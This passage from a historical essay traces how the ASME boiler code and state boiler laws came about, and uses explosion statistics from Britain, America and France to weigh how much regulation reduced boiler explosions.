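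A five-member Board of Boiler Rules wrote the technical requirements. *The True Harnessing of Steam* says ASME assembled this board in 1906, but ASME's *Engineering History* says Massachusetts established the board, which published its rules in 1908. The second account is more plausible, since a private society could not have given the board legal authority. The first rules filled only three pages. They limited pressures, to 25 psi for cast-iron boilers, and set requirements for plugs and rivets.

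The board still has five members. Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules*, a state law, makes a state boiler official the chair and gives the other seats to an operating engineer and representatives of boiler users, manufacturers and insurers. Another section of the same chapter gives the board's rules the force of law once the state has filed them, so the legislature does not have to vote on technical details such as plate thickness.

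Ohio acted after a disaster of its own on 17 May 1910, when three boilers exploded together at a tin-plate works in Canton, killing at least 15 men. One expert blamed a hurried attempt to connect a newly fired boiler to the others, and another blamed cold feed water. Farm Collector reports that Ohio's steam engineers had sought an inspection law for years, and that two bills had failed in the legislative session before the explosion. Ohio had also reportedly become a dumping ground for old boilers banned in other states, which dealers repainted and coated with tar to make them look sound.

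The Ohio law passed in May 1911 and created another board of boiler rules. From July 1912, the board banned lap seams on traction engines, the steam tractors that farmers used. The ban also covered engines from other states, so an engine that was legal where it was built could be illegal in Ohio.

Each state that wrote its own rules added to this problem. A maker who sold across the country had to follow several sets of rules, submit to several inspections and put several official stamps on each boiler. According to Brennan, C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, once saw a boiler with 22 stamps. Even manufacturers who disliked regulation therefore had good reason to want a single national standard. Their association had adopted Hartford's specifications in 1889, but those did not bind any state.

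### The committee of 1911

Edward Meier, ASME's president in 1911, proposed a national code. He was also president of a boiler manufacturing company and an active member of the manufacturers' association. According to Invention & Technology, John Stevens, who chaired the drafting committee, had served on the Massachusetts board.

ASME appointed the committee on 15 September 1911. Besides Stevens and Meier, it included an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two more boiler manufacturers. Seventeen advisers joined them. Four came from ASME's railway subcommittee, two represented boiler users, and others represented insurers, makers of threshing machines and makers of various kinds of boiler. None represented the men who worked beside boilers. A few years later, California put union members on the committees that drafted its own boiler orders.

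Many of the people the code would affect objected to it. Some engineers and company officials thought it too complicated or too restrictive, and some boiler manufacturers opposed its limits on pressure. Railway managers wanted inspection rules different from those for factory boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest "propaganda for state control of boiler design", and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

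The committee accommodated some of these objections. It confined its first rules to stationary boilers, which left out locomotives, and wrote separate rules for boilers already in use. It also negotiated over the text. The specification for boiler steel began as one from the American Society for Testing Materials. The committee discussed it with steel producers and boiler manufacturers on 16 September 1914, and their associations approved a modified version on 9 October but then proposed further changes. Boiler tube makers approved a specification for their product in September 1914.

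In its final report, the committee told ASME's council that the rules "will not entail undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". The committee said this partly to win support, but it also shows the limits of what they attempted. Much of the code required everyone to use methods that careful makers already used.

ASME printed a 114-page version in 1914, according to the library record for its *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914). Meier died before the code was finished. The committee submitted its final report on 13 February 1915, and ASME published the code that year as the "Edition of 1914", so some histories date it to 1914 and others to 1915.

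### What the code required

California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprints the code. Its central rule sets the highest pressure at which a boiler may work:

P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

P is the allowed pressure and TS is the strength of the steel, both in psi; t is the thickness of the plate and R is the inside radius of the shell, both in inches. E is the efficiency of the lengthwise joint, and FS is the factor of safety, which had to be 5 for a new boiler. The formula is the earlier one for hoop stress, rearranged to give pressure and adjusted for the weakness of the joint. Pressure could exceed P only while the safety valves were blowing, and then by no more than 6 per cent.

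**Materials.** The strength in the formula had to come from tests on the steel itself. The steelmaker pulled one sample from every plate until it broke, bent a second double while cold, and bent a third double after heating it red hot and plunging it into water. Neither bent sample was allowed to crack on the outside of the bend. Ordinary boiler plate had to break at between 55,000 and 65,000 psi, and the code limited phosphorus and sulphur, which make steel brittle. Steel for plates next to the fire also had to pass a test in which the maker notched a sample, broke it in three places and looked for hidden seams or cavities.

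The steelmaker stamped each shell plate in three places with his name, the grade, the minimum strength and a batch number. The boilermaker had to leave at least one of these stamps visible on the finished boiler. False stamps had been a common complaint under the steamboat law of 1852. The code made them harder to use by allowing the buyer's inspector to watch the tests at the steelworks and the buyer to have the steel analysed again.

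**Joints.** The efficiency of a joint is its strength as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. A designer had to work out each way the joint could fail and use the weakest. Suppose a lap joint in three-eighths-inch plate has two rows of rivets, with holes 13/16 of an inch across and 2⅞ inches apart in each row. Consider a strip as wide as that spacing:

- Solid plate would break at 2.875 × 0.375 × 55,000, or about 59,300 pounds.
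- The plate left between the holes would tear at about 42,500 pounds.
- The two rivets would shear at about 45,600 pounds, using the code's figure of 44,000 psi for steel rivets.
- The plate would crush against the rivets at about 57,900 pounds.

The joint would therefore tear between the holes, and its efficiency is 42,500 divided by 59,300, or 72 per cent.

The code banned lengthwise lap joints on new high-pressure boilers more than 36 inches across. Makers had to use a butt joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge and are riveted between two metal straps, one inside the boiler and one outside. The pull then runs almost straight through the joint, so the plate bends much less as the pressure changes. Smaller boilers could keep their lap joints up to 100 psi.

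A boiler needed two safety valves unless one of three inches or less was enough. The valves had to release steam as fast as the boiler could make it and keep the pressure from rising more than 6 per cent above the limit. An inspector could test this by closing every other outlet and forcing the fire to its maximum. Makers had to mark each valve with the amount of steam it could discharge in an hour. The code prohibited shut-off valves between a safety valve and the boiler.

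### The Grover boiler under the code

The table shows how these rules worked together for a boiler the size of the Grover boiler, with a radius of 36 inches and plate three-eighths of an inch thick. It uses 55,000 psi steel, the lap joint from the example above, and an efficiency of 85 per cent for a good butt joint. The last row uses the minimum factor of safety of 6 that California proposed for new boilers without ASME's stamp.

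| Boiler 72 inches across | Bursting pressure | Factor of safety | Allowed pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap joint, 72 per cent | 411 psi | 5 | 82 psi, but banned on a new boiler this wide |
| Butt joint, 85 per cent | 487 psi | 5 | 97 psi |
| Butt joint, without ASME's stamp | 487 psi | 6 | 81 psi |

The boiler with the butt joint then needs enough safety valves. The fire heats roughly 1,900 square feet of surface, made up of the inside of the tubes and part of the shell. The code assumed that each square foot in a boiler of this type could make five pounds of steam an hour, or 9,500 pounds in all. Two four-inch valves that lift a tenth of an inch discharge about 10,000 pounds an hour at 100 psi, so they are just large enough. Finally, the maker tests the boiler hydrostatically at one and a half times its working pressure, or 146 psi, and stamps it with ASME's symbol, his own name and a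 serial number.

The Grover boiler had passed a slightly harder test in 1891. The formula would not have ruled the boiler out either, since it allows 82 psi even with the lap joint if the metal is sound. Only the ban on large lap joints directly addressed the defect the investigators blamed.

Some people still think engineers misidentified the cause of the cracks. Jim Templin, a contributor to the railway preservation forum that reprinted The Locomotive's article, argues that they came from punching rivet holes, which hardens the metal around each hole, and notes that thousands of lap-seam boilers ran safely, including large ones in Britain. The code also addressed this possibility, so engineers could build a safer joint without settling the argument. It required makers to drill the rivet holes in the shell, or to punch them undersized and then cut them to full size, which removed most of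 the damaged metal.

The rules for new boilers did not apply to the lap-seam boilers already in use. California's draft orders would have let an owner keep a boiler that did not meet the rules if an inspector examined it thoroughly and found it safe. An inspector had examined the Grover boiler in the same way and found it safe before it exploded.

### From a private text to state law

ASME could not make anyone follow its code, but California's draft orders show how a state could. One short clause made the whole code part of the state's rules, with changes to ten paragraphs on existing boilers. Another clause barred the installation of any boiler without ASME's stamp unless it passed a special joint inspection and had the higher factor of safety. By the table, the higher factor would lower the working pressure of the Grover-sized boiler by 16 psi, or a sixth.

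California's orders also dealt with an old weakness of private inspection, that a boiler could stay in use after its insurer had rejected it. The orders let certified insurance inspectors do the state's annual inspections, but a company that refused or cancelled insurance on a boiler had to tell the state at once where the boiler was and why it had been refused or cancelled. The orders exempted farm boilers and locomotives in interstate commerce.

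A library record for the New York State Industrial Commission's *Rules for the construction, installation, inspection and maintenance of steam boilers* (1917) shows paragraph numbers that match those of the ASME code. The paragraphs on existing boilers took effect in July 1917 and those on new boilers in January 1918, which gave makers six more months to change their designs. By the early 2000s, according to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province had adopted at least part of the code by law.

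States that adopted the same code could still disagree about who was qualified to inspect a boiler. State and city inspectors set up the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919 to solve this. C. O. Myers, one of its early leaders, called it "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee" and summed up its aims as one code, one inspector and one stamp. An inspector with the Board's commission could examine a boiler at the factory, and the maker could then register it with the Board, so officials in other states did not need to repeat the inspection.

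Registration cost between 25 cents and $3, depending on the boiler's power. By 1924 the Board had commissioned 338 inspectors and authorised 75 manufacturers, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp. Brennan's centenary history puts current registrations at 1.8 million items a year, an estimated 90 per cent of the boilers and pressure vessels made in North America. The Board also publishes model laws for states to copy. Its *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel* law reserves seats on a state board for owners, makers, repairers and an operating engineer, among others.

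### Interpretations and revisions

The 1911 committee asked ASME to appoint a permanent committee to revise the rules as engineering advanced. The permanent committee would meet at least once every two years to hear anyone with an interest in the rules. ASME now publishes a new edition of the code every two years.

Between editions, an engineer who is unsure what a rule means can write to the committee, which publishes its answer as an *interpretation*. If he wants to use a material or method the rules do not cover, the committee can approve a *code case*, which permits it under stated conditions. A successful code case may later become part of the main text.

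Welding shows why the code needed revision. The 1914 edition was written for high-pressure boilers with riveted seams. According to Brennan's chronology, in the 1930s makers built the first welded drums for power boilers, inspectors began to X-ray the welds, and the first welded drum was certified under the code. Welding removed the overlap that had concealed cracks like the one at Brockton, and X-rays let inspectors look for flaws inside the metal.

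States have different ways of keeping up with such changes. The Maine Legislature's bill *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels* (1957) required the state's board to follow the ASME code "as nearly as practicable", including its amendments and interpretations. Ohio was more cautious. When its officials received about fifteen interpretations from ASME in 1965, they advertised them in newspapers and held a public hearing before adopting them.

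Ohio's procedure partly addresses Parker's complaint about the power of a private society. If a law automatically accepts whatever ASME decides, unelected engineers can change what is legal, but if the state must approve each change, its rules may fall years behind. ASME's main safeguard is the make-up of its committees. The 2013 edition of its *Rules for Construction of Power Boilers* describes the committee that approved it as balanced among the interests concerned.

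The code grew from 114 small pages in its first edition to more than 16,000 larger ones in the 2001 edition, which filled 28 books, 12 of them on nuclear power plants. More than 800 volunteers were working on the code at any one time. The original formula survives in places. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Maximum allowable working pressure*, inspectors still use plate thickness, steel strength, joint efficiency, diameter and a factor of safety to set the limit for pressure vessels installed before September 1937.

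## How many explosions came before each rule, and what the rules changed

Parliamentary papers, insurance records and shipping directories give a rough count of the explosions before each boiler rule. Dozens came before the first weak law, hundreds before the first that seems to have worked, and thousands before a national code. The effect of the rules is harder to measure, because the number of boilers kept growing and boilers were improving for other reasons too.

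### The British count

The figures for Britain up to 1869 come from a table that the select committee of 1870 published with its evidence. Bartrip reprints it.

| Decade | Explosions | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 | 36 | 4.3 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 | 21 | 2.2 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 | 118 | 1.8 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 | 338 | 2.0 |
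| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 | 588 | 2.0 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 | 926 | 1.5 |
| Total | 904 | 1,565 | 2,032 | 1.7 |

The number of recorded explosions roughly doubled every decade from the 1830s, partly because record-keeping improved. The high death toll per explosion in the 1810s suggests that only the worst cases were recorded then. Marten's index, excluding marine boilers, lists 726 explosions up to the summer of 1866, close to the total of about 735 implied by the parliamentary table. This match is only limited evidence that the counts are complete, because both probably drew on the same inquests and reports and could have missed the same explosions.

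Deaths from boiler explosions certainly rose between about 1840 and 1869, but the risk from each boiler may not have. Bartrip compares deaths with a Victorian estimate of the horsepower of Britain's stationary engines and finds that deaths grew faster than horsepower over this period. However, the estimate may be too high for the early years. Such an error would weaken Bartrip's point, although he thinks it would strengthen it. If engines had less power in 1840 than estimated, their power grew faster afterwards, and deaths outpaced it by less.

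Britain averaged 41 explosions and 41 deaths a year from 1878 to 1885, down from 48 explosions and 71 deaths a year in the 1860s, even though it was using many more boilers.

### The American count

The official estimate of 2,562 deaths from American steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 is probably low. Langlois and colleagues cite the historian Louis Hunter's estimate of 3,270. Their own figures cover only the western rivers, but they checked newspaper and government reports against shipping directories. Multiplying their yearly rates by their estimates of traffic gives 288 explosions and about 3,070 deaths between 1825 and 1860.

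The figures for land boilers start much later and come mainly from Hartford Steam Boiler. The company counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Of these, 47 were in sawmills and other woodworking mills, 18 in locomotives and fire engines, and 15 in steamboats and other vessels. Hartford later reported 254 deaths in 1886, 264 in 1887 and 331 in 1888. Babcock & Wilcox report 198 explosions for 1887 and say that the year was fairly typical of the previous ten and that many explosions went unrecorded.

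ASME estimates that the United States had some 100,000 boilers by 1890. If about 180 exploded each year, the annual rate was one in 550, while the usual British estimate was one in 2,000. The comparison slightly overstates the gap because the Hartford company counted every boiler separately when several burst together. For example, it counted five explosions when five boilers burst at a Chattanooga planing mill in October 1889. Even so, this way of counting could hardly explain such a large difference.

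### The toll at each milestone

The table shows how many explosions and deaths were on record by the end of the year before each rule.

| Rule | Where and since when | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1817: a British committee recommends inspecting passenger steamships | Britain, 1800 | up to 14 | up to 55 |
| 1838: first American steamboat act | Western rivers, 1825 | 76 | 655 |
| 1852: second American steamboat act | Western rivers, 1825 | 225 | 2,256 |
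| 1855: the Manchester association starts inspecting | Britain, 1800 | about 300 | about 600 |
| 1882: Britain provides for expert inquiries | Britain, 1800 | about 1,500 | about 2,300 |
| 1907: Massachusetts boiler law | United States, 1880 | about 5,000 | about 7,500 |
| 1915: ASME code | United States, 1880 | over 6,000 | nearly 10,000 |

Several of these numbers are estimates. The row for 1817 uses the total to the end of 1819, and the row for 1855 spreads the explosions of the 1850s evenly over the decade. The row for 1882 includes an estimated 50 explosions and 62 deaths a year for 1870 to 1877, in line with the averages that MPs used in 1879. The last two rows apply the American toll of the 1880s, about 180 explosions and 280 deaths a year, to later years. That is probably too low, since explosions killed 383 Americans in 1905.

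All the totals omit some explosions. Britain had no official register before 1882, the Hartford company relied on newspapers for its count, and the steamboat figures leave out the eastern states and everything before 1825.

Many explosions happened after somebody had already proposed the remedy, so the table also does not show how many explosions people *needed* in order to work out each rule. The House bill of 1832 would have made steamboat crews keep water flowing into the boilers at landings. Congress first required pumps that could do this in 1852. From 1833 to 1851, 194 steamboats exploded on the western rivers and about 2,000 people died. Low water probably caused many of these explosions, though not all. In Britain, the select committee called in 1871 for an inquiry into every explosion, but Parliament did not provide for this until 1882. From 1872 to 1881, there were roughly 470 more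 explosions and nearly 600 more deaths.

The rule against lapped seams came faster. In December 1906, 21 months after the Grover disaster, a boiler of the same diameter exploded at a shoe factory in Lynn, Massachusetts. The boiler was ten years old, and licensed men looked after it. At least 15 people were hurt, but nobody died, because work had not yet started. Power Magazine's *This month in POWER* recounts that the engineering magazine's editors called it the fourth very disastrous explosion in the state within a few years to come from a crack under a lapped seam. Massachusetts passed its boiler law the next year, and by 1915 the ASME code had banned such seams on large new boilers. Inspectors had been finding cracked seams by the thousand since the 1880s or earlier, so they had plenty of warning without the disasters.

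### Counts and rates on the western rivers

Judging whether steamboats became safer requires dividing explosions by some measure of exposure. Langlois and colleagues use person-miles (one passenger or crew member travelling one mile). Their yearly rates average 0.054 explosions per million person-miles for 1825 to 1830, 0.008 for 1846 to 1851, and 0.002 for 1853 to 1860. They conclude that steamboats had been getting steadily safer long before federal regulation.

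Part of that improvement came from western steamboats carrying more people for their size as time went on. If a boat carries twice as many people, its explosions per person-mile fall by half, even though its boiler is just as likely to burst. The last column of the next table therefore uses the tonnage of boats in service, from the same paper. Each rate is the total for a period divided by the total exposure in that period.

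| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles | Explosions per 100,000 tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–30 | 27 | 202 | 0.049 | 24 |
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 0.021 | 16 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,557 | 0.009 | 9.7 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 0.002 | 3.0 |

Between the first and third periods the rate fell by more than 80 per cent measured by person-miles, but by about 60 per cent measured by tonnage. In the years before the 1852 act, the tonnage rate barely moved, from 9.9 in 1839–45 to 9.5 in 1846–52, while the person-mile rate fell by about a fifth. Tonnage has the opposite fault of understating the improvement, because boats became faster and ran on more days of the year, so each ton travelled further. The real improvement in those years was probably between almost nothing and a fifth. After 1852 both rates fell by about 70 per cent or more.

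The earliest rates are also less certain than they look. The paper prints the same passenger and crew mileage for 1830 as for 1828, although there was 29 per cent more tonnage in 1830. This is probably a copying mistake, and it makes 1830, already the worst year on record, look even worse. A mileage in line with the neighbouring years would lower the 1825–30 average from 0.054 to about 0.048, too little to change the overall picture.

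Deaths followed a different pattern from explosions. Only ten people died in boiler explosions on the western rivers in 1853, the first year under the new act. From 1858 to 1860, an average of 115 people died each year, slightly more than the average of 111 from 1839 to 1852. Traffic had grown so much that the risk of dying per mile was still less than half what it had been, but someone who read about each disaster in the newspaper could easily have thought the law had failed. For 1860, Scientific American listed 474 steamboat deaths from all causes across the country. Boiler explosions caused 125 of them, including 45 on one boat at Baton Rouge, and a collision on Lake Michigan killed 300.

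By then a traveller's risk of dying in a steamboat boiler explosion was low even by later standards, at about 0.028 deaths per million person-miles for 1853 to 1860. Car accidents of all kinds in the United States killed 0.026 people per million vehicle-miles in 1987, although the steamboat figure covers only explosions.

### Testing the acts of 1838 and 1852

A fall in the explosion rate after 1852 might have continued an older trend. To separate any effect of the 1852 law from such a trend, Langlois and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. The result here was the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles in each of the 36 years from 1825 to 1860. The factors were the passage of time, the average age of the boats, the number of people they carried, and a variable set to 0 through 1852 and 1 from 1853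 on.

The coefficient on that last variable was −1.049. Because the model uses logarithms, this multiplies the explosion rate by e^−1.049, or 0.35, so the rate after 1852 was about 65 per cent lower than the other factors would predict. The estimate is imprecise because the data cover so few years, and they are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 34 to 81 per cent. The estimated reduction in deaths was 83 per cent, with an even wider range.

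The authors also tried other dividing years. Dividing at 1848 or 1850 gave no significant effect, while dividing at 1854 or 1856 gave a significant but weaker one. This suggests that something changed at about the time of the act.

The exact number may not be reliable. The model implies that 10 per cent more people on each boat would raise explosions *per person-mile* by almost half, which is hard to believe. The effect of crowding also disappears if the variable for the 1852 act is left out. The variables for crowding, time and the new law all increased together, so the regression can't easily separate their effects. The tonnage figures are useful because they show a drop of 69 per cent without any model, after a period in which the rate had been almost flat.

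A second test asked whether one equation could describe the years before and after the act equally well. This is called a Chow test. It compares the errors of a single equation for the whole period with the combined errors of two separate equations. The single equation had squared errors of 7.936, and the separate ones had 4.61 and 0.50. With four coefficients in each equation and 36 years of data, the test statistic is

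F = [(7.936 − (4.61 + 0.50)) / 4] / [(4.61 + 0.50) / 28] ≈ 3.9

The paper, a first draft from 1994, gets 5.31 because it subtracts 0.50 from 4.61 in the top line instead of adding them. The correct value is still above 2.71, the threshold for significance, so the conclusion that the pattern changed holds. But the later equation is based on only nine years, including 1852, when the new inspections had not yet begun on the western rivers.

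Langlois and colleagues then projected the old trend forward and applied it to the actual traffic. They estimated that about 131 explosions would have occurred from 1853 to 1860 without the change, compared with the 47 that did. At 10 to 12 deaths each, the 84 additional explosions would have killed some 900 to 1,000 people. The gap narrows from 17 explosions in 1853 (22 projected, five actual) to four in 1860 (ten projected, six actual). If the old trend would have continued, the act mostly brought forward an improvement that would have come anyway. But if the tonnage figures are the better guide, that trend had nearly stalled, and the act achieved more.

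The paper found no significant effect for the 1838 act and did not print the results. Yet explosions fell sharply after the act passed, from 14 in 1838 to 7, 7 and 5 in the next three years, and the tonnage rate stayed well below its earlier level. A test on such small numbers can miss a real effect. Still, the act seems unlikely to have caused the drop, because its inspectors were lax and people rarely went to prison under it. Hunter dates the mature design of the western steamboat engine to the end of the 1830s. This may explain the timing better, since builders who all made much the same engine could correct its faults one by one.

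### What else changed around 1852

Better equipment reached the western boats at almost the same time as the new law. Besides the glass water gauge, the most important device was probably the *doctor pump*, which could feed the boilers while the boat was stopped. River men called it that because it cured the boilers' ills. Langlois and colleagues say it came into wide use in the years just before 1852. Boilermakers also switched from cast iron to wrought iron for the ends of boilers.

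There were 16 explosions in 1850, 10 in 1851, 16 in 1852 and 5 in 1853. A drop that abrupt fits a law with a starting date better than the gradual replacement of equipment. If new pumps and gauges had been the main cause, explosions should have begun to fall before 1853. New equipment is still a serious rival to the act as an explanation, because it could spread quickly on the rivers, where the average boat was only a little over three years old.

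The law also required better pumps, and Langlois and colleagues think it sped up the adoption of steam gauges, which attracted some 30 patents in the 1850s after almost none before. It may therefore be impossible to divide the credit between the law and the better equipment. They attribute most of the law's effect to its hydrostatic tests, which seems doubtful because a boiler corroded to half its thickness could pass one. The new inspectors could also reject a boiler on sight and take away an engineer's licence, and the regression cannot separate the effects of these powers from those of the tests.

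Changes in ownership are a weaker explanation. The authors suggest that a boat with one owner gets closer supervision than a boat with many. Sole owners held 17 per cent of boats in 1840 and 27 per cent in 1860, while the share held by groups of five or more fell from 32 to 14 per cent. But steamboats also became safer in the 1830s, when the large groups' share grew.

### Why British deaths fell

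Britain's improvement began without any law on factory boilers. Bartrip lists several possible causes but does not measure them. In the 1850s boilermakers began to tie the flat ends of boilers to the shell with long bolts and triangular plates. From about 1866 they bent the edge of the end plate over to meet the shell, which eliminated the angle iron that had often cracked. They began using mild steel, which is stronger than wrought iron, in 1865, and in the 1870s they began drilling rivet holes and riveting by machine.

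These changes came at the right time and dealt with faults that had caused many earlier explosions. An owner might keep an old boiler for decades, so the changes would have worked slowly, and the decline was in fact gradual.

Private inspection can explain only part of the fall in explosions. Inspectors covered less than a fifth of British boilers in 1870, so even if they halved the number of explosions among those boilers, the national total would have fallen by no more than about a tenth. Inspection could have contributed more later, as more owners took out insurance. The Employers' Liability Act was passed in 1880, too late to have affected explosions in the 1870s.

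The 1882 act had little visible effect on the number of explosions, which averaged 43 a year from 1878 to 1881 and 39 from 1883 to 1885. But owners now had to report every explosion, including those that hurt nobody, so the later count is more complete and explosions may have fallen more than the figures show. Deaths fell further, from 51 a year to 29. Much of that drop comes from one bad year, 1880, when 71 people died. Better medical care may also have saved some of the injured.

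### Britain and America in 1905

Leveson gives 14 deaths in Britain and 383 in the United States for 1905. America would have needed 27 times as many boilers as Britain for the risk per boiler to be equal. That is very unlikely, since the estimated number of boilers in America in 1890 was no higher than the lowest estimate for Britain in 1870. American boilers were therefore more dangerous, though nobody can say by how much.

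Her explanation, that Britain had enforced standards and America had not, can only be part of the answer, because British deaths had already fallen to about 29 a year by the mid-1880s, when the country still relied on insurers, liability and public inquiries after explosions. By 1905 British law did require a competent person to examine every factory boiler thoroughly at least once every 14 months, under the Factory and Workshop Act of 1901. Fitch, who worked in boiler insurance, blamed the difference between the countries on American "hustle" and the rapid growth of American industry, while British laws and working conditions were more settled, but he had no figures to support this. American owners were working their boilers harder than before. ASME puts the typical pressure in American boilers at 30 psi in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890.

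### Locomotives and the act of 1911

Locomotives should offer a cleaner test of regulation, because federal regulation of their boilers began at a known date, when Congress passed a locomotive boiler inspection act in 1911. Fitch explains that under the rules that followed, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency for railways, had to approve the design, construction and inspection of these boilers. Insurers had done little to control the risk, because most locomotive boilers were uninsured.

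Locomotive explosions were common in America before the rules took hold. Railway Wonders of the World's *A Safety Locomotive Boiler*, an undated article about a new design, says that one American locomotive blew up every week on average, while British locomotives hardly ever did. Around 1916 Fitch reported a "noticeable decrease" over the previous year or two. He gave no numbers, and two years is a short time for judging rare events, so his remark is only weak evidence of a decline.

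### After the code

The ASME code mainly governed new boilers, so it could not make all boilers safe at once. In 1915, the year ASME published it, Hartford's inspectors found 178,992 defects, of which 22,077, or 12 per cent, were dangerous. The share in 1889 was 8 per cent, though the rise may only mean that inspectors had become stricter. More than a century after the explosion at Greenwich, the inspectors in 1915 also found 1,489 safety valves with too much weight on them.

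In the 1880s boilers alone killed about 280 people a year in the United States. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* counts 127 deaths from boiler and pressure-vessel accidents in all of North America in the ten years from 1992, or just under 13 a year. The code must have contributed to the decline, but so did welding, X-ray inspection and the electric motors that replaced many factory steam engines. Human error was the leading cause of the accidents that remained.

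## Other early high-energy technologies: did rules or disasters come first?

France regulated high-pressure boilers in 1823, when it had about two hundred steam engines and none had caused an accident there. If those rules worked, a country can write an effective safety code before anyone there dies in an accident. This section tests the same point on four other technologies: nitroglycerine, a blasting explosive; the Comet, the first jet airliner; nuclear reactors; and nuclear explosions, which some physicists feared might set fire to the atmosphere.

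| Technology | First use | First major failure | First binding rules | Deaths before the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure boilers in France | about 1815 | after the rules: 58 explosions from 1827 to 1848 | 1823 | none known in France |
| Nitroglycerine in Britain | early 1860s | 1866, in Panama | 1866 for transport, 1869 for licences | at least 55 worldwide by the first act, over 60 by the second |
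| Comet airliner | 1952 | 1954, from metal fatigue | general rules before it flew, fatigue rules after 1954 | 56 from fatigue |
| Nuclear reactors | 1942 | 1952, at Chalk River in Canada | siting policy from 1947 | none known from reactor accidents |
| Nuclear explosions | 1945 | 1954, Castle Bravo | 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere | none from ignition, an uncertain number from fallout |

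### The French boiler rules

The French rules began as a ban on high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of a dwelling, which kept them out of towns. The Minister of the Interior, Corbière, imposed it after Paris newspapers reported explosions in Britain and the United States. The historian Fressoz (2014), in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820*, dates the ban to March 1822. His later paper, *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, gives 1823, but officials were already arguing about the ban in the summer of 1822.

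The health council of Paris refused to apply the ban. It argued that anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by adding weight to the valve, so the ban threatened every steam engine in the city. The council was willing to license a boiler if the owner promised to stay below two atmospheres. The prefect of police would not rely on a promise and wanted the boiler's construction to make it safe.

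Corbière gave way and asked the Academy of Sciences for a remedy. In April 1823 a committee that included the mathematician Laplace and the physicist Ampère proposed two discs of fusible alloy and a second safety valve, locked out of the workers' reach. The British parliamentary committee of 1817 had already suggested the locked valve, and the Paris health council had proposed fusible discs in 1819, after an early pressure cooker exploded. So the French acted before their own boilers had exploded, but they used lessons others had drawn from earlier explosions.

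An ordinance of October 1823 made both devices compulsory and put the state's mining engineers in charge of testing each boiler and inspecting it once a year. *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823* (Becquey, 1825) specified that one disc had to give way at 10°C above the boiler's working temperature and a wider one at 20°C above. The engineer then tested the boiler with water at five times its working pressure, whereas the American act of 1852 required one and a half times. If the boiler held, he screwed on a copper plate showing its permitted pressure, had the screw heads filed flush and stamped each one with a fleur-de-lis. Becquey also warned that fusible alloy softens before it melts, so French officials knew of one weakness in the discs several years before the Franklin Institute tested them.

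In 1828 the government added a formula for the thickness of the plate:

t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d is the boiler's diameter in centimetres and n is the steam pressure in atmospheres. The formula resembles the one for hoop stress, with a very large safety margin. The mining administration wanted new plate to withstand ten times the working pressure, because the quality of iron varied and a worn boiler still had to pass the test. Under French law, the standard Mississippi boiler, 42 inches across and working at 110 psi, would have needed plate 0.68 inches thick instead of a quarter of an inch. With quarter-inch plate, it could have worked at no more than about 26 psi.

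Many owners ignored the rules. In 1827 the mining engineer for Haut-Rhin, in Alsace, reported that only four of the 20 boilers in his district had fusible discs. Industrialists at nearby Mulhouse refused to lock up the second valve, because then nobody could check whether it had stuck. Breaches were so common that judges did not think a single breach was enough to convict an owner.

By the 1860s, about six in 10,000 boilers exploded each year in France. Fressoz finds a similar rate in Britain, where the law did not regulate factory boilers, but a rate of only about two in 10,000 for British boilers that insurers inspected. Thick plate took longer to rust through, but someone still had to find the rust. A French mining engineer inspected each boiler once a year and only from the outside, while the British insurers inspected five times a year, including once from the inside.

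These figures do not prove that the French rules were useless, since nobody knows how many boilers would have exploded without them. Fressoz thinks the rules set a minimum standard, and that an uninsured British boiler was more dangerous than the average French one. The rules also seem to have encouraged a safer design. Their formula required less metal for a narrow vessel, which helped the engineer Julien Belleville sell boilers made of small water tubes.

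In 1865 the French government abolished both the thickness rule and the yearly inspection, under pressure from industrialists. A decree of 1880 restored yearly inspection and extended it to the inside of the boiler. From 1882 to 1892 the annual rate was 4.8 explosions per 10,000 boilers in France, 4.9 in Britain, 2.2 in Germany and 20 in the United States.

France had been able to act early partly because it was behind Britain in adopting steam boilers. Britain already had thousands of them in 1817, so a new standard would have meant either replacing many of them or exempting them, which would have given their owners an unfair advantage over newcomers.

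### Nitroglycerine

The Italian chemist Ascanio Sobrero discovered nitroglycerine in 1847, and Alfred Nobel turned it into a blasting agent in the early 1860s. A knock can set the liquid off, but builders accepted the danger because it broke rock much faster than gunpowder. According to PBS, gangs at the bottom of the Central Pacific Railroad's Summit Tunnel in California advanced 4.38 feet a day with nitroglycerine and 2.51 with gunpowder.

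On 3 April 1866, seventy cases of nitroglycerine exploded aboard the steamship *European* at Aspinwall, now Colón, in Panama. Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad* gives 50 deaths, and George Mowbray's *Tri-Nitro-Glycerine as Applied in the Hoosac Tunnel* (1872) gives 47. The cargo was shipped as "glonoin oil", a name that would have meant little to most dockers. Thirteen days later, a leaking crate of nitroglycerine exploded in San Francisco when a Wells Fargo employee used a hammer and chisel on it. Mowbray gives eight deaths there, while an 1867 city directory on SFgenealogy gives nine.

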